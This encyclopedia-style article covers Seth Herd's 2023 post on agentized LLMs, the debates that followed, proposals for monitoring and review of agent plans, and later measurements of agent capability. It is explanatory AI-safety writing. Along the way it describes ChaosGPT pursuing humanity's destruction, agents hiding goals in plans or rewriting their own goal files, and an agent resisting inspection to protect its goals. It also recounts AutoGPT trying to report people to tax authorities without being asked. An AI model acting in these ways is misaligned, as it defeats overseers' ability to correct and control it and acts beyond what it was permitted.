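# Seth Herd's "Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape"

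## AutoGPT and the ten claims of April 2023

*Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* is a short post that Seth Herd published on 9 April 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. It is about programs that run a large language model (LLM) in a loop so that the model works toward a goal over many steps. AutoGPT was the best known of these programs. Herd made ten claims about them. He argued that they might well lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as generally competent as a human, and would soon put it in many people's hands. He also argued that they would make some of the work of alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that fit with human ones, easier than most researchers had thought.

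Herd wrote the post quickly, when AutoGPT was ten days old. LessWrong posts often open with an "epistemic status", a line on how much the author trusts what follows. Herd's was "head spinning, suddenly unsure of everything in alignment", with a further warning about the predictions. Herd took the list-of-ten format from another post, which recommended it for getting ideas out fast, and hoped to start a discussion. When a reader objected to the format in the comments, Herd defended it as a way to stop obsessing over drafts, but admitted that the tone had been a little bombastic.

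Herd completed a PhD in 2006 and researched computational cognitive neuroscience until the end of 2022, building neural network models of how the brain handles vision, executive function, episodic memory and decisions. Herd then began working on AI alignment full time and is a research fellow at the Astera Institute.

### How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next. A language model agent adds a scaffold, an ordinary program that prompts the model repeatedly, stores its notes and runs its tools. Commenters in 2023 also called the scaffold a "wrapper". Herd coined "agentized LLM" for such a system, using "agency" loosely to mean the flexible pursuit of goals. Herd soon switched to "language model cognitive architecture" and then, in a comment on Fowler's *Scaffolded LLMs* (2023), to "language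 model agent" as the more intuitive and general term. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a LessWrong reference page that Herd last edited in 2024, gives the settled definition, in which the language model does much of the cognitive work while the other components make the system goal-directed and fill gaps in the model's abilities.

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, created AutoGPT and uploaded it on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, created BabyAGI after noticing people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondering whether a model could run the entire company. Both histories are in Kahn's *Fortune* article *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023).

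BabyAGI is the easier of the two to follow. The user writes an objective and a first task in English, and the program then repeats the same steps until someone stops it. It sends the model the first task on the list, along with the objective and any relevant stored results, and saves the answer in a database. It then prompts the same model for new tasks, giving it the objective, the latest result and the remaining tasks. Finally, it prompts the model to put the whole list in a better order. The script Nakajima released had about a hundred lines of code.

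The instructions for Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, in a version from shortly after Herd's post, list web search, long-term and short-term memory, and file storage and summarising. By default, the program paused after each action so that the user could approve it, approve a batch of further actions, or quit. A "continuous mode" removed the pause, but the developers advised against using it because the program might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise.

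Suppose, as an invented example, that a user gives such a loop the objective "find a room in town where a chess club of twenty can meet on Thursday evenings, and draft an email asking for it" and the first task "list possible rooms". The scaffold sends both to the model, which returns a search command. The scaffold runs the search, the model narrows the results to the public library, a church hall and a pub, and the scaffold stores that answer. At the next prompt, the model lists three new tasks: draft the email, check the library's Thursday hours, and find out what the hall charges. At the last prompt of the first turn, the model moves the email to the bottom of the list because the recipient isn't known yet.

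In the second turn, the scaffold takes the top task, "check the library's Thursday hours", and sends it to the model with the objective and the stored list of rooms. The model requests the library's web page, which gives a closing time of five o'clock, and the scaffold stores this too. This rules out the library, so the model adds the task "check whether the hall is free on Thursdays", and the reordering puts it first. All that carries over between turns is English text in the scaffold's files, and a person could read all of it.

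The real programs of April 2023 were rougher than this. Kahn noted that Nakajima's original version did not carry out its own answers. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, which makes a software library for linking prompts together, likewise describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". LangChain's team was among those who soon built versions that did act on the internet. Significant Gravitas called AutoGPT an experiment, expensive to run and possibly poor at complex business work. Herd's post also calls the existing programs "pretty limited and error-prone", but it forecasts progress in the near future on the grounds that people had built them in days.

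### Why a scaffold might raise a model's intelligence

The first five claims are about capability. Claim 1 is that agents like AutoGPT and BabyAGI may turn the first signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, into something much stronger.

In claim 2, Herd explains why, drawing on cognitive science. He thinks human intelligence depends on splitting a problem into separate pieces of thinking and on applying thought to earlier thoughts. The scaffold adds rough versions of three faculties that the bare model has little of: executive function (the planning and self-control that keep a person on a task), reflection on one's own thinking, and episodic memory (the memory of particular things one has done). In the chess club example, the ordered list serves as executive function, the prompts that review each result as reflection, and the database as episodic memory. On a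 profile page, Herd compares current language models to people with no episodic memory and very little executive function.

These additions need not work as they do in the brain, and they leave the model itself unchanged. The rest of the post depends on this second point. Training a model like GPT-4 takes a large company, but if programmers can add planning and memory from outside, anyone with paid access to a model can build an agent and try to improve it.

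Claim 3 is that this had proved easier than Herd expected. Herd had long thought that self-prompting would imitate some advantages of human thought, but had not foreseen that GPT-4 would make useful multi-step planning so simple. The first programs took about three days to build, and by Herd's account GPT-4 wrote all of BabyAGI's code, so improvements might come as easily. Building a program that planned without acting in three days shows that a planning loop is easy to write, but it is only slight evidence of how hard it would be to make an agent reliable over a long task. One reader who had spent a few days with both programs reported in the comments that they were surprisingly bad at multi-step work, even at writing blog posts from a list.

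Claims 4 and 5 describe two recent techniques that programmers could build into the loop. HuggingGPT let a language model use other AI models, such as vision models, as tools, which would give an agent senses and new ways to act. Herd was struck that GPT-4 could learn to use other software from so few examples, perhaps forty. Reflexion had a language model improve on its own earlier attempts, which would let an agent get better at a range of tasks.

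### Many agents, many owners

If agents are this easy to build, many people will build them. In claim 6, Herd calls this "terrible news for capabilities", meaning that AI would become more powerful before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. He also predicts that within a year the internet will be full of LLM bots thinking things up and doing them, which makes this the only one of the ten claims with a deadline.

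Claim 7 is that the problems of alignment, and of coordination between the people building AI, had become far more urgent. Herd's example was ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT that somebody had given the goal of destroying humanity and creating chaos. Herd judged it too stupid to get very far, but better models and better scaffolds would make it smarter, and the post says that watching it gave Herd a first visceral fear of AGI. Much writing on AI risk concerned systems that do terrible harm while pursuing some other goal. In a reply to a reader, Herd explained that ChaosGPT differed because destroying humanity was its goal, whereas for an unaligned AGI it would be a subgoal or a side effect.

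In claim 8, Herd predicted that watching agents think would change people's minds about AI, and that more AI scares would follow. Herd did not guess in the post how this would affect politics. In the comments, Herd expected ChaosGPT to do "immense good" for public awareness of AGI risk, but still wanted such experiments shut down as far as possible.

Public opinion mattered to Herd because of claim 9, that the world will contain many AGIs under many people's control. Anyone can start a weak agent, whether to run a social media account or to attempt the destruction of humanity, and the agents on sale will get smarter with time. Herd added that defence is harder than offence, so nobody can hold off out-of-control AGIs indefinitely. Herd gave no argument for that premise in the post, but did in the comments, after a reader pointed to cryptography as a field where defenders have the edge. Herd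 replied that for the world to stay safe in the long run, every world-ending attack has to fail. Claim 9 therefore depends less on the general balance between attackers and defenders than on whether a single agent in private hands could ever do damage on that scale.

### Goals and reasoning in English

Claim 10, the hopeful one, is that alignment and interpretability "might be a lot easier" in some important respects than most researchers had assumed. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system and why the system behaves as it does. This is hard with neural networks because their workings consist of an enormous mass of numbers.

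Herd gave two reasons for hope. Agents take their goals as English sentences, so a developer can write the goal down instead of trying to train it into a network and guessing whether the training worked. Agents also reason about those goals in English, much as people do, and Herd expected that reasoning to improve as models did. An agent's chain of thought (the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts) and the scaffold's stored notes form a readable record of how the agent got from the goal to the action. Herd called this "incredibly easy interpretability".

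The record helps only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the agent's behaviour. Some of the thinking happens inside the model during each call and doesn't appear in the record. When a reader raised this in the comments, Herd agreed and suggested that a scaffold that made the model work in smaller steps would make more of its thinking visible.

Herd fenced the claim in with three problems that it does not solve.

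Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would be good if it were pursued. A goal stated in English can still be terrible. The post gives the example of a suggestion that agents have the top-level goal of "reducing suffering", to which Herd answered "No! No! No!" A commenter explained that an agent could meet that goal by painlessly reducing the human population to zero. In the starker case of ChaosGPT, Herd explained in a reply that the agent was aligned, at least at first, with the intent of the person who started it, but was still an example of bad outer alignment.

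Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal it was meant to have. Herd allowed that this problem might return if developers used an agent's work to train the model further, because the training could produce "mesa-optimizers". These are processes inside a trained network that pursue their own objective, which may differ from the one the trainers intended. The English goal in the prompt would then be only part of what steered the system.

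Alignment stability is Herd's term for whether an agent's goals stay the same as it learns, remembers and sets itself subgoals. The agent may misinterpret its starting goal or lose it under layers of subgoals, and if it keeps learning, its behaviour will shift over time. Herd had argued in an earlier post, *The alignment stability problem*, that a sufficiently intelligent agent with one coherent goal will try to protect that goal from change. But humans have many preferences, so an AGI may have to balance many goals, and its understanding of them is likely to change as it learns. The networks of the time did not keep learning after release. Herd thought this explained some of the optimism about aligning them, but did not expect it to last, since people would want agents that learn.

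These exceptions narrow claim 10 from "alignment is easier" to the claim that it is easier to give an agent roughly the goal you intend at the start, and easier to notice when the agent goes wrong. Herd wrote in the comments that the approach helps with "initial alignment, corrigibility, and interpretability", where corrigibility means that the system lets people correct it.

Even the narrower claim would matter a good deal if agents were also the easiest route to powerful AI. Herd told one critic in the comments that the idea had seemed so important because, for a while at least, the easiest way to make AI more capable might also be the easiest to align. Competitors will skip a safe design that costs more, but here commercial pressure would favour the design whose reasoning people can read. The hope in claim 10 and the danger in claims 6 to 9 therefore both depend on how easy agents are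 to build. If agents had turned out to be hard to build, there would be fewer bots to fear, but also less reason to expect developers to choose systems that reason in English.

### The proposal for global monitoring

Claim 10 doesn't solve the problem in claim 9, because an agent that faithfully pursues whatever English goal it receives will also do so for the next person who creates a ChaosGPT. The post therefore ends with Herd's view that preventing hostile behaviour by AGIs would ultimately require very strong global monitoring, "including breaking all encryption". Herd had suggested a version of this in *The alignment stability problem*, where he doubted that anyone could stop experiments with agents unless a governing body, helped by an AGI, could at least intercept and decrypt all communications to search for AGI projects.

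Readers attacked the sentence at once. One replied that breaking all encryption would break the internet without solving the problem, and called the idea totalitarian. In the comments Herd admitted discomfort with that side of it, and described it as an alternative to letting the leading AGI control the whole world, which was the best workable answer to a world of many AGIs that Herd had yet heard. Elsewhere in the thread Herd suggested that a superintelligent AI would do the decrypting. After people on Twitter began to cite the line as typical of alignment researchers, Herd regretted including it because it was not critical to the main point. In a later reply to the same reader, Herd wrote that it nevertheless played "an absolutely critical role" in any overall hope for human survival. The argument about agents stands without it, but the post has no other answer to the danger in claim 9.

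## Objections and the fuller argument in 2023

Some readers who disliked the encryption proposal offered alternatives. One asked why OpenAI couldn't monitor its own models and leave cybersecurity firms to deal with the public ones. Herd replied that people could already run open-source models with no ethical training on their own computers, and that those models would improve. He had the better of this argument, because a company can cut off an agent that depends on its servers but not one that runs on somebody else's. Another reader thought it almost physically impossible to ban encryption, given the existing infrastructure, and suggested tracking the chips that AI runs on. The reader who had seen the line quoted on Twitter argued that it added nothing even for a LessWrong audience, because people had to spend time debunking it.

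Most of the comments on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* were about the more basic question of whether such agents would ever work well enough to be dangerous or useful.

### Whether a better scaffold would help

The reader who had found AutoGPT and BabyAGI so bad at multi-step work was surprised that they drifted, because GPT-4 stays on topic in an ordinary chat. The reader thought that people in a chat keep the model on topic without noticing, by giving hints and asking again when an answer misses the point. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described similar trouble in *On AutoGPT* (2023). The program strayed from its task, got stuck in loops and left things half-finished, and most of the good reports were of things GPT-4 could do anyway with a little more prodding.

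Herd agreed that the programs weren't impressive yet, but predicted that scaffolds would "definitely add cognitive capacity" and might easily add a lot. The reader who had tried the programs was worried too, because even such crude code worked, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Google would probably pursue the same idea more carefully than hobbyists had.

Another commenter found AutoGPT's failure reassuring. They argued that even a bare-bones loop should bring out GPT-4's raw ability to find its way around the world if it had one, and that no simple scaffold would supply that ability if it didn't. Since AutoGPT was more than a bare-bones loop, they thought its failure counted against the whole approach. They added that if larger and larger models kept failing in the same way, people could take this as evidence that the entire architecture was safe. The commenter wasn't certain of any of this, and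 joked about having to admit they were wrong if somebody made the program succeed the next month by adding one silly trick.

Herd answered that "doesn't work after a couple weeks" is very different from "doesn't work", and that many failures had obvious remedies. If an agent gets into a loop, the scaffold can prompt the model to check whether the agent's recent goals look repetitive, and use the result to choose the next step. Herd conceded that no improvement to AutoGPT would turn GPT-4 into an AGI capable of killing everyone, but asked what the same improvements would do with GPT-6. The commenter replied that GPT-6, like GPT-4, would be that dangerous almost out of the box or not at all.

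The concession weakens claim 1, which was about GPT-4, and leaves only the forecast that scaffolds will add something to each new model. That forecast requires the commenter's all-or-nothing premise to be wrong, and another reader gave a small reason to think it is. This reader had been trying to run long games of Dungeons & Dragons with ChatGPT as game master. Without a scaffold, ChatGPT forgot what had happened. It did much better when the reader started a new conversation from a summary each time the old one filled up. The reader's next idea was to have a second copy of the model, a "secretary", prune the transcript after every turn. This was one hobbyist's impression, but it compared the same model with and without a scaffold, which was the relevant comparison. Someone else expected larger gains from training a model specifically to work inside a scaffold, but only later agents could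 show how much each approach contributed.

### Whether the text shows the thinking

The commenter who expected scaffolds to fail also objected that the thinking inside the network was fundamentally disconnected from the English monologue in which AutoGPT "thinks", and that the monologue was much the weaker of the two. The commenter argued that a truly general intelligence would have noticed the opportunity the loop gave it and worked out how to put its own thoughts into words. GPT-4 had not, and the commenter thought it lacked the internal structure even to try.

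Herd replied that linking thoughts together is vital to human intelligence, and admitted that the case needed a longer post. His reply addresses whether written reasoning could make an agent smarter, but not whether people could rely on that reasoning to learn what the agent was doing. On the second question, the objection is strong for a single call to the model but weaker for a long plan. In the chess club example, the model might choose the church hall for reasons it never writes down. But it keeps nothing between calls, so those reasons can't affect the next step unless they leave some trace in the notes. This gives less protection as models become able to work out more in a single call.

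Another commenter expected a mismatch between what a model prints and how it reaches its answers, so researchers would still need to study the insides of networks. Herd agreed that the printed text wasn't "a totally trustworthy indicator", but considered it a big help, and expected interpretability researchers to spend more of their time on enormous written trains of thought. A reader pointed out that agents would talk to themselves too fast for anyone to follow. Herd suggested that simple monitoring networks could read along and warn when plans began to depart from the agent's goals. Readers also worried that agents might stop reasoning in plain English, and Herd accepted that this could become a problem.

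### How much of this was new

Several readers objected that alignment researchers had already expected LLMs to be turned into agents. One had kept quiet to avoid speeding this up. Another had raised it on LessWrong many times, and recalled a saying that a one-line script could turn "GPT-10" into something dangerous. Herd replied that the agents themselves were no surprise, but that people had largely missed how much easier they would make initial alignment, corrigibility and interpretability. Herd had overlooked this too, and would otherwise have been "shouting about it."

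Some people had already noticed this. Before the first GPT model came out, one commenter had spoken with a researcher at a major AI company whose main reason for working on language models was essentially claim 10. Herd later credited David Shapiro, whose 2021 book proposed giving such systems ethical goals in English, and Tamera Lanham, who proposed in 2022 that people or other AI systems should review a model's written reasoning. Herd's own contribution was mostly the point about incentives, that readable agents might be the ones people used.

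The same reader who complained about the list format doubted that even this changed the landscape. The reader argued that researchers could solve the problem of GPT-based agents and everyone could still die three months later from another kind of unaligned AGI. Herd answered that people should start working on this problem without stopping work on everything else.

### The human abilities a scaffold could copy

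Herd published the promised longer post on 18 April 2023, nine days after the first. It is slightly less optimistic and connects agents to an older field, the study of cognitive architectures. These are computer models of the mind in which separate parts for memory, perception and action work together. Herd had helped to combine one of the best known, ACT-R, with neural networks. In ACT-R, a central component chooses the next mental step. Herd argued that a language model could do that job and much more.

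In an ordinary chat, the user supplies the executive function by having a goal, writing a prompt, judging the answer and deciding whether to try again. The reader whose agents had drifted gave much the same explanation. Herd compared AutoGPT's distractibility to that of people with frontal brain damage, and proposed that the scaffold should keep restating the long-term goal to the model. Episodic memory would also help, because GPT-4 seemed to work better with a short, relevant prompt than with a long one, and a scaffold that retrieved only the right notes would keep distracting material out.

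Herd expected these additions to reinforce one another. Suppose an agent fails to order a hairbrush online. Using executive function, the scaffold first prompts the model to identify which part of the task was difficult. If the trouble was placing the order, the scaffold searches the agent's memory for orders from similar websites. If the agent couldn't find a hairbrush at all, the scaffold searches for occasions when one appeared under another name. Better judgement about what went wrong makes the memory more useful, and that judgement improves when there are more past cases to draw on. The same goes for software tools, since an agent can remember which ones have failed on similar problems.

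The post also sketches how an agent might decide when to stop and think, as a person does before stepping onto a rickety bridge. The model estimates an option's expected reward, its risk and the time pressure as numbers. If reward minus risk plus time pressure is less than 5, the scaffold prompts the model for another prediction of what would happen and updates the estimates. For example, if the reward is 6, the risk 3 and the time pressure 1, the total is 4 and the agent thinks again. If the time pressure then rises to 2, the total is 5 and it stops deliberating. Further rules move the agent to another option, or back to its larger goal if time runs too short. Herd called this procedure insanely arbitrary, but thought people make every complex decision by something like it.

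Progress could compound if each improvement raises the value of the others, but the evidence for this was thin in April 2023. Different programs had demonstrated different parts of the combination, and Herd acknowledged that the use of memory in AutoGPT and BabyAGI was largely untested. The comparison with the brain gives a reason to try the combination, but an agent's parts exchange short pieces of text and are much less richly connected than the brain's. Herd thought text would carry enough information for a good deal of useful thinking. He also warned that calls to the best models are slow and expensive, which might push developers toward designs that are harder to read.

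For safety, Herd proposed including goals about accepting correction among an agent's top-level goals, and having the scaffold bring them up often enough to guide the agent's behaviour. He warned in a footnote that an agent with the goal of keeping its goals stable might not want anyone to inspect its thoughts, because the inspector might then change its goals.

### Internal independent review

In July 2023, Herd added a more specific safeguard, "internal independent review". Suppose the chess club agent discovers that the church hall gives charities a discount, and plans to write that the club is a charity. The review would go roughly as follows.

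1. Before the agent acts, the scaffold starts a new instance of the language model. The new instance has seen none of the earlier work. It receives only the plan and the agent's goals, which in this case include "do not deceive anyone".
2. The scaffold asks it a set of scripted questions, such as how likely the plan is to fulfil the goals, how it could fail, and what its worst possible side effect would be. The reviewer might answer that the plan breaks the rule against deception and that the hall could find out and turn the club away.
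3. The scaffold asks further new instances how likely that side effect is, words the question in several ways and averages the answers.
4. If the likely harm exceeds limits that the developers have set, the agent doesn't send the email. The scaffold asks for a different plan or refers the matter to a person.

Herd compared the reviewer to a newcomer judging a committee's plan without having sat through its meetings. To get a harmful plan through, one instance of the model would have to outwit a system of other instances. The method resembles Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. But Anthropic uses the rewritten answers to train the model, whereas Herd's reviewer only blocks actions. When a reader asked whether the reviewer's score would feed into training, Herd said it wouldn't. He hoped developers would avoid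 training agents by reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for the results it gets), because this would bring back the problem of optimising a badly defined goal. The reader was pessimistic because continuous training of that kind seemed "a no-brainer from a capabilities standpoint".

Herd expected the review to have a low "alignment tax", the extra burden of making a system safe. Developers would already want to check whether a plan is likely to work, and adding a question about harm would take little extra work. This argument is persuasive about the price of the extra calls. A veto is a greater burden, because the agent then has to find another plan or wait for a person, and Herd granted that developers would be under pressure to avoid a reviewer that vetoed too much.

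Another weakness is that a reviewer using the same model as the planner has the same blind spots, even though it doesn't share the planner's conversation. Herd suggested using different models and more elaborate questioning, and cited Tree of Thoughts, a method that has a model explore and prune several lines of reasoning. It raised GPT-4's success at an arithmetic puzzle from 4% to 74%. But the consequences of a plan are much harder to check than the answer to an arithmetic puzzle, which a program can easily verify. A plan might also contain phrases that sway the reviewer, such as "this very safe and beneficial plan". Even a sound reviewer may understand the agent's goals differently from the people who wrote them.

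Herd therefore didn't think the review was reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. It was one of several layers, along with written goals, ethical training of the underlying model, and outside review of the agent's reasoning by people and other AI systems. Herd called the whole set messy but the best chance available. People building agents had meanwhile described difficulties Herd hadn't foreseen. Herd still put the chance that language model agents would reach full AGI in the near future at perhaps 40%, and guessed it would take four years, give or take two.

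### Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's estimate

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, made a more optimistic case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). They pointed to two well-known failures of reinforcement learning. In one, developers rewarded a program for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets instead of finishing. In another, a program meant to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it didn't need. They argued that a developer can tell a language model agent to win the race or open the chests, and the agent can use the model's common sense to work out what the targets and keys are for. Like Herd, they also counted on people being able to read the agent's goals and plans.

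To show how this might affect the risk of losing control of an AGI, they started from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, which multiplies four probabilities. Each is the probability of one step, given that AGI exists and the earlier steps have happened. "Power-seeking" here means an AI system trying to gain influence that people didn't intend it to have.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
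|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids power-seeking is much harder to build | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Overall risk | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The overall estimate depends heavily on the size of the reductions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini said the risk should fall by about a factor of ten, but their first set of numbers reduces it by a factor of two hundred and their second by a factor of about five. All three reductions also rest largely on the assumption that the sentences in the agent's files govern what it does, so if that is wrong, all three shrink. The estimate also leaves out people who use AGI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, so it doesn't cover the kind of risk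 ChaosGPT raised.

They considered the possibility that an advanced model, "GPT-10", might have its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans. They thought this unlikely, because nobody tells the model that its answers are steering an agent, and it would have to store any long-term scheme in notes that people can read. GPT-4 could also grade each plan for effectiveness and danger, and the scaffold could stop the agent whenever a plan failed this check. This is similar to Herd's review, except that the reviewer is an older, less capable model, which is less likely to have a secret goal but easier to fool.

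A commenter objected that training could already undo the first of these protections. The commenter said companies were training models on ratings, by people or other models, of fairly long pieces of their work, which teaches a model that it may be the core of an agent. The model could pick up dispositions that carry over badly to new situations, whatever goal the prompt contains. Kirk-Giannini replied that a model answering hundreds of thousands of unrelated users would still have to work out which prompts came from an agent, form a plan to manipulate it, and store the plan where nobody would notice. The commenter then predicted that companies would train separate models to act as agents, and might give them background on their situation and access to memory. Kirk-Giannini answered that a model trained to act as an agent and then left to run on its own is not a language agent in the essay's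 sense, and that the essay claims only that some ways of building agents are safer.

That reply preserves the claim about safety but weakens the forecast. The low risk figures assume that people will build the safer kind, and the commenter expected other kinds to be more useful or more profitable. Herd's argument has the same weakness, because it also depends on the easiest agent to build being one whose goals come mainly from the prompt.

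### Fowler's doubts about natural language

In a June 2023 post on scaffolded LLMs, Stephen Fowler agreed that having agents pass information in English was an obvious advantage. But Fowler thought the optimism premature, because a model may not interpret a phrase the way a person would, even when nothing is pushing it to deceive. Researchers had found "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely. Malicious or bigoted text in the training data might also leave a model with associations that nobody intended. Fowler imagined a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy leading an agent to behave in a Machiavellian way. There was little evidence of a practical danger. Newer models no longer had those glitches, and Fowler spent a few hours looking for harmful prompts that a casual observer would miss but found none.

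The ordinary ambiguity of English is a harder objection to dismiss. Fowler relayed an account from Dan Neidle, who had asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. Neidle said it found them and then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. A reader of the log could follow each step, but Neidle hadn't asked for the last one. Readable reasoning helps people catch such a mistake only if somebody reads it before the agent acts.

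Fowler also saw a danger in the structure that makes agents easy to inspect. If a goal sits in its own labelled file, the agent can easily edit it. An AGI that consisted of a single neural network would have to understand its millions of weights before it could change itself in a controlled way, whereas an agent with access to its scaffold could rewrite a prompt. Open development might make this worse. Programmers copy and extend the agents that get results, including on instructions such as "make me as much money as possible", so the designs that spread would be the ones that pursue goals most effectively, not necessarily the safest.

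Herd agreed with nearly all of this in the comments but was still relatively optimistic, because every other practical route to AGI seemed to have the same problems and lacked the readable reasoning. Herd also thought a hostile character would be hard to sustain from one step to the next, since each new instance of the model has no memory of earlier calls. Even so, Herd put the chance of failure at "something like a vague 50%".

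## How agents became capable and widespread, 2024 to 2026

Around the end of 2024, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, Herd commented on how the predictions in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* had fared. Herd wrote "I'm not sure" about whether agents had changed the alignment landscape. Plenty of people were working on the alignment of language models, but Herd wanted more of them to think about the extra problems of agents. Progress had been a bit slower than Herd expected, though agents still seemed likely to be the first AGIs powerful enough to transform the world or endanger it.

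Herd gave two main reasons for the delay. First, chain of thought worked less well by default than Herd had expected. People reason step by step but rarely write every step down, so a model that learns from ordinary text sees few complete examples. Companies had to train models specifically to reason in steps, as OpenAI did with o1 in 2024. Second, agents were bad at reading web pages because their HTML is messy. Developers spent their time working around the failures until models could look at a page as an image. Herd had also expected more enthusiasm for improving agents, but developers mostly preferred to improve models. The better models also made much better agents.

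### From scripted to trained reasoning

OpenAI didn't publish its full method for training o1, but the general idea is to give the model problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions or programming tasks with tests. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, an automatic check scores the answer, and training makes the model more likely to reason in ways that score well. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to break hard steps into easier ones, to recognise and correct its mistakes, and to try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

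The scaffolds of 2023 were meant to supply much the same abilities through scripts, such as BabyAGI's task-ordering prompt and Herd's proposed check for loops. A reasoning model does much of this within a single chain of thought, in whatever order the problem requires. By early 2025, Herd assumed that developers would mostly train these skills into models, since training had produced the best results, though scaffolds might still add something. In 2023 he had hoped that developers would keep reinforcement learning away from agents, but the reader who called it a no-brainer for capabilities was right.

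Trained self-checking is also relevant to a common argument that agents can't manage long tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right and a single failure spoils the whole task, it completes a five-step task with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and a twenty-step task with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. On this view, agents need several "nines" of reliability, such as 99.9% per step, before they are much use. Herd replied that people succeed at long projects despite making plenty of mistakes, because they check whether each part has worked and try again if it hasn't.

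As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once. Its chance of getting through a step rises from 90% to 97.2% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9). It now completes the five-step task 87% of the time and the twenty-step task 57% of the time, although its first attempts are no better than before.

But the agent has to recognize when a step has failed. A programmer's tests usually reveal a broken function within seconds, while a badly chosen research question may look fine for months. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it needs results that can be scored. If this account is right, agents should have improved fastest on work that is easy to check.

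### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of agents' progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent should complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours and the agent's horizon is h hours, the curve puts the chance of success at 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of five hours, the agent would complete 83% of one-hour tasks and 20% of twenty-hour tasks. The horizon measures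 how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the second figure literally, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newer model and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026 Cotra had guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March that guess already felt much too low.

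METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold under METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, had already reported the faster pace and predicted that it would ease once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of companies' spending on computing.

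The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a horizon of three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

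METR's data also count against the simplest form of the compounding-error argument. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that its failures depended more on the task than on chance. If random slips had given it even odds on every such task, it would have passed all six attempts on only about one task in 64.

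The figures are much lower for real work. OpenAI measured its own agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and Udinmwen (2026) reported the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. A horizon of a working week would suggest far better results than 46% on tasks this short. Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% reliability in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Those extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

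Part of the gap comes from how METR measures. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people whose times determine the task lengths are new to the work. Someone who already knows a project would often need much less time, so a "week-long" task may take an insider only a day or two. But measurement doesn't explain the whole gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

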